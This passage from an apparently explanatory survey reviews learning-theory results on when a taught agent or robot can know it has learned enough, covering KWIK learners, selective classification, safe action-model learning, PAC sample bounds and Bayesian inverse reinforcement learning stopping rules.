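This gap can make a score of 100% wrong only for preconditions with "or". As shown earlier, a score of 100% can be trusted for preconditions that use only "and" if the agent can detect the conditions and the grades are right.

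The gap may explain why 0.29% of the actions that STAND scored at 100% on the 2026 artificial task were wrong. STAND could express the task's preconditions and every grade was correct, so these errors must have come from the search, unless some scores were slightly below 100% and the researchers grouped them with the rest when they sorted the scores into narrow bands.

Weitekamp and colleagues say that STAND would give 100% to every prediction when its loose and strict descriptions had both shrunk to the correct decision tree. But the scores would also all be 100% if both shrank to the same wrong tree.

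STAND's tolerance of conflicting labels is useful when a teacher makes an occasional mistake, but it removes a warning that the assumptions have failed.

A weaker guarantee is possible when no available rule is perfect. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that a learner can in theory match the best rule in its set if it can decline some questions. But that rule may be wrong on some of the questions the learner answers. Their exact method is too hard to compute in general, so they approximate it.

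### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, formalized the idea of a learner that recognizes its own ignorance. The learner faces a series of situations and must either answer each one or reply "I don't know". If it replies "I don't know", it sees the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. A run fails if any answer falls outside a set margin of error, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also have a limit.

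The simplest method that meets this standard keeps a version space and answers only when all the rules in it agree. When the learner says "I don't know", at least two rules disagree, so the correct answer eliminates at least one of them. A learner that starts with |H| possible rules can therefore say this at most |H| − 1 times.

Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. Ten patrons could fill the roles of instigator and peacemaker in 90 ways, so the learner replies "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for each group of patrons might need to give that reply 1,024 times.

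The situations do not have to be random, and an opponent could even choose them to be as unhelpful as possible. This suits interactive teaching, where the next example depends on the teacher's choices and the agent's mistakes. But a limit on the number of "I don't know" replies does not determine when they happen. A learner could answer 50 similar problems with certainty and then be unsure about the 51st. The absence of "I don't know" replies shows that the teaching is finished only if a single possible rule is left.

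The limit can also be too large to be useful. Li, Littman and Walsh point out that it can grow exponentially with the number of features when preconditions are joined by "and". With 20 yes-or-no features, about a million rules (2^20) fit a single correct example. In the worst case, the next examples are all incorrect and each eliminates only one rule, so the learner could reply "I don't know" about a million times.

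A learner that instead guesses "incorrect" whenever it is unsure makes at most 21 mistakes. It never accepts a wrong action, so it errs only by rejecting correct ones. It starts out rejecting everything. Its first mistake leaves the strictest rule with 20 conditions, one for each feature, and each later mistake removes at least one of them. Most of the million "I don't know" replies therefore come from the need to be certain that an action is wrong.

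Learners need even more labels when the labels contain random errors, because no single label is conclusive. Li, Littman and Walsh give a formula for how many tosses a learner needs to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. To be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs 738 tosses, and it must answer "I don't know" each time until then.

### How often can an error-free learner answer?

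A learner that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be useless. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener study how often a learner can answer without making a mistake. They use "coverage" to mean the share of situations in which the learner answers. This differs from the coverage of a conformal interval.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no error-free method can answer more often than one that answers whenever all the consistent rules agree. If a method answers a question on which two consistent rules disagree, its answer could be wrong, because either rule could be the true one.

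If the learner trains on m random examples, then with probability 1 − δ:

coverage ≥ 1 − (0.69 × K + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m

K is the number of possible rules or possible situations, whichever is smaller. With 100 possible rules and 1,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that the learner will answer at least 92.8% of new situations.

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible situations, and the formula requires about 73 million random examples to guarantee 99% coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their example uses rules that each accept exactly one situation, so seeing that one situation is incorrect reveals little about the others. A precondition that specifies all 20 features is such a rule.

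When the number of possible rules is infinite, even unlimited random examples may not help. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider a learner that uses a straight line to separate two kinds of points that lie on two facing arcs. However many points it has seen, for any new point there is a line that fits all the earlier ones but puts the new one on the wrong side. The learner can therefore never be certain about a new point, so its coverage is zero. Coverage can be high for more ordinary data, such as points drawn from a few bell-shaped clusters.

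They also describe a way to check whether the rules agree without listing them. The learner adds the new case to its examples, first with one label and then with the other, and each time checks whether any rule still fits all the examples. If it finds a fitting rule for both labels, it doesn't know the answer. An agent like AI2T's could do this for each proposed action if it had a practical way to search all the rules it can express.

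### Accepting only actions that earlier examples support

A learner can avoid the most demanding part of the problem if it only needs to be sure about the actions it takes. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) presents such a learner for planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The learner is meant for tasks where a failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body.

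The learner records the state of the world before and after each action in successful runs. It assumes that an action requires everything that was true every time someone took it. This is the strictest precondition that fits the observations.

The safety proof starts from the fact that the real preconditions must have been true every time the action succeeded, so they are all on the learner's list. Any new state that satisfies the whole list therefore satisfies the real preconditions, and the action will work.

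Second, the learner must predict the result correctly. If it ever saw the action change something, it recorded that change as an effect. If the action sets something to a value but the learner never saw it change, that thing must already have had the value before every observed use. The learner has therefore listed the value as a precondition, so it correctly predicts that the value stays the same.

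To stay within the limit, the learner refuses many actions that would have worked. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads it. After seeing only this run, the learner will not drive an empty truck from B to C, because the package was on board the only time it saw that trip. It also will not pick up a package at A, because it has never seen that done. A second run removes the unnecessary conditions on driving.

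Stern and Juba also calculate how many runs are enough for the learner to solve nearly all the problems it will face:

runs = (2 × ln d × A ÷ ε) × (V + log₂(2A ÷ δ))

Here A is the number of actions, V is the number of variables that describe the world, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. After that many runs, with probability 1 − δ, the learner will fail to find a plan for at most a fraction ε of solvable problems. The truck example has 12 actions and two variables with up to four values. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 7,260 runs.

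So many runs are needed largely because each trip is learned separately. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presents a method that learns general rules that apply to any truck and any location. For a similar example, its formula requires 324 runs. In tests on 12 standard planning domains, the method needed at most two runs to learn the true preconditions and effects. The formulas have to cover the worst case, so they can greatly overstate how many runs an ordinary task needs.

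Juba and colleagues also prove that no other safe method could accept more actions given the same runs. Anything that was true in every observed use of an action might be a real precondition, so a method that ignored it would risk failure.

If the assumptions held, a tutor built this way would never accept a student's wrong step, but it would reject correct steps that looked unfamiliar. It could therefore be safe in Stern and Juba's sense and still have low model-tracing completeness. The approach also assumes that preconditions join their conditions only with "and", that the learner can observe everything relevant, and that actions always have the same effects.

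Stern and Juba's method learns only from successes, whereas Aineto and Scala also use failures to update the loosest rules. A planner that uses the loosest rules may propose actions that fail, but if it finds no plan, none exists. In Aineto and Scala's experiments, having both sets of rules helped the agent reason better early in learning.

### How many random examples are enough?

A teacher may accept a small error rate instead of certainty. The standard calculation assumes that the examples are random, the labels are correct and the true rule is among those considered. If a rule is wrong in more than a fraction ε of situations, the chance that it agrees with all m random examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

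There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable risk of failure, gives the number of examples:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

For preconditions joined by "and" over 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. To have an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the learner needs (21.97 + 3.00) ÷ 0.01, or about 2,500 examples. That is far fewer than the 73 million needed to guarantee certainty in 99% of situations, because this learner doesn't have to identify which of its answers are wrong.

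The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features, even though the number of possible rules grows exponentially. With 400 features, as in the artificial test of STAND, the formula gives about 44,000 examples. With 20 features, allowing two alternatives joined by "or" roughly doubles the requirement, to about 4,700.

If there is only one possible rule, ln|H| is zero and the formula gives 300 examples, which matches the 3/n rule for a test with no failures. The other 2,200 examples are needed because the same data are used both to choose a rule and to prove a limit on its error. A teacher can avoid needing them by testing the finished agent on new random problems.

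### Why well-chosen examples can replace thousands of random ones

The formula for random examples allows for bad luck, such as many similar problems in a row, which a teacher who knows the true rule can avoid. Suppose the precondition requires two of the 20 features and the other 18 are irrelevant. She first gives two correct examples that differ in all 18 irrelevant features, which eliminates every rule that depends on any of them. She then gives two incorrect examples, each missing only one of the two required features, which leaves the true rule as the only one that agrees with all four examples.

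In general, a precondition with k conditions needs only k + 2 such examples. These are harder to construct in real problems, because a teacher can't always change one feature without changing others and may not know which features the agent uses. But even the conversion lesson, which wasn't designed to be efficient, needed only five examples to single out one rule among 729.

The calculation for random examples does not apply when the teacher chooses them. It assumes that a bad rule will probably get at least one example wrong, but a teacher can keep choosing problems on which the bad rule happens to be right. The teacher who used only multiplication problems with a 1 in a numerator could have given 2,500 of them without exposing her agent's mistake.

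The unanimity argument still applies because it doesn't depend on how the examples were chosen. Four well-chosen examples rule out every candidate but the true rule. If the true rule was never a candidate, the agent can be certain and wrong, however skilled the teacher is. A random test can still reveal the problem because it checks the agent's answers without assuming anything about its rules.

### A robot that estimates how far it falls short

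Robots often learn goals that no short list of conditions can describe, such as driving smoothly while avoiding traffic. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) presents a way for a robot to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. The robot estimates how probable each goal is, rather than eliminating goals that don't fit.

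The robot represents a possible goal as a set of weights on features of the situation, such as a large penalty for collisions and a small reward for staying in the right lane. It assumes the teacher usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. A goal becomes more probable if the demonstrated actions score higher under it than the alternative actions do. The robot then plans its behavior for the most probable goal.

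To judge whether that behavior is good enough, the robot draws a large sample of goals, with more probable goals appearing more often. For each one, it calculates its shortfall:

shortfall = (best possible result − robot's result) ÷ (best possible result − result of acting at random)

If the best possible behavior earns 100 points under some goal, random actions earn 20, and the robot earns 92, then the robot falls 8 points short of the best. That shortfall is 10% of the 80-point gap between perfect and random behavior. Dividing by this gap gives the teacher a percentage she can interpret, whatever units the goal uses.

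The robot sorts the shortfalls to find a level that 95% of them should not exceed. To allow for sampling error, it picks a slightly higher value than the sample alone would suggest. With 100 sampled goals, for example, it uses the 99th smallest shortfall instead of the 95th. It stops asking for demonstrations when that shortfall is no higher than the teacher's limit.

This calculation doesn't require random demonstrations. If the teacher repeats herself or shows only situations that fit many goals, those goals remain probable and the estimated shortfall stays high. In a small test, the robot asked for more demonstrations when the researchers gave it redundant or ambiguous ones.

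### Did the robot stop at the right time?

Trinh and colleagues tested the method in four simulations: moving around a grid, driving in traffic, landing a spacecraft, and guiding a robot around a pit of lava. They compared it with two simpler stopping rules. One ended teaching when the robot's behavior had not changed over several demonstrations. The other set aside some demonstrations and ended teaching when the robot's behavior matched all of those.

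They scored each rule with F1, which falls both when a robot stops too early and when it is ready but doesn't stop. In the grid and driving tasks, the new method's F1 was close to the maximum of 1. The rule based on unchanged behavior typically needed somewhat fewer demonstrations there, but its F1 was much lower. A robot's behavior can stay the same just because the latest demonstrations taught it nothing new, so a teacher who stops when an agent seems to have settled risks stopping too early.

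The rule that set demonstrations aside had about the same F1 as the new method, with no significant difference. But it needed more demonstrations, partly because the robot could not learn from the ones set aside.

Earlier work offered strict mathematical guarantees for this kind of learning, but they required an impractical number of demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues calculated that a 2004 bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10% on a set of grid tasks. The new method needs far fewer because it estimates the shortfall from the demonstrations it has received.

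The method's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were poor. But the rate at which robots wrongly declared themselves ready passed 5% when only about 20% were poor.

In a user study, 11 people taught robots in the grid and driving tasks with all three stopping rules, without knowing which was in use. The new method stopped when the estimated shortfall was at most 30%. Afterwards, participants watched what the robot had learned and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intentions.

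| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid | Rating, grid | States demonstrated, driving | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated shortfall | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Unchanged behavior | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Demonstrations set aside | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The new method needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. Ratings are also an indirect test of whether the robot stopped at the right time, and Trinh and colleagues do not report how often the true shortfall was within the limit for these participants.

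With the new method, people needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher, even though 14% of their demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The simulated teacher picked situations at random, and the researchers think people chose more informative ones. When the robot chose the situations itself in simulation, it needed only about 13% fewer demonstrations. This suggests that a person's choice of examples can greatly reduce the number needed, though the two figures come from different experiments.

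The robot's confidence still depends on the assumptions that it uses the same features as the teacher, interprets her actions correctly and can plan well for any goal it considers. If she cares about something the robot has no feature for, such as noise, every goal in its sample will ignore noise. The estimated shortfall could then drop close to zero while the robot keeps doing something she dislikes.

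Like conformal coverage, the shortfall is an average, so it can be small even when an agent fails completely in rare cases. A tutor that failed on one unusual kind of carrying but handled every other addition problem perfectly might have a shortfall of only 1%.
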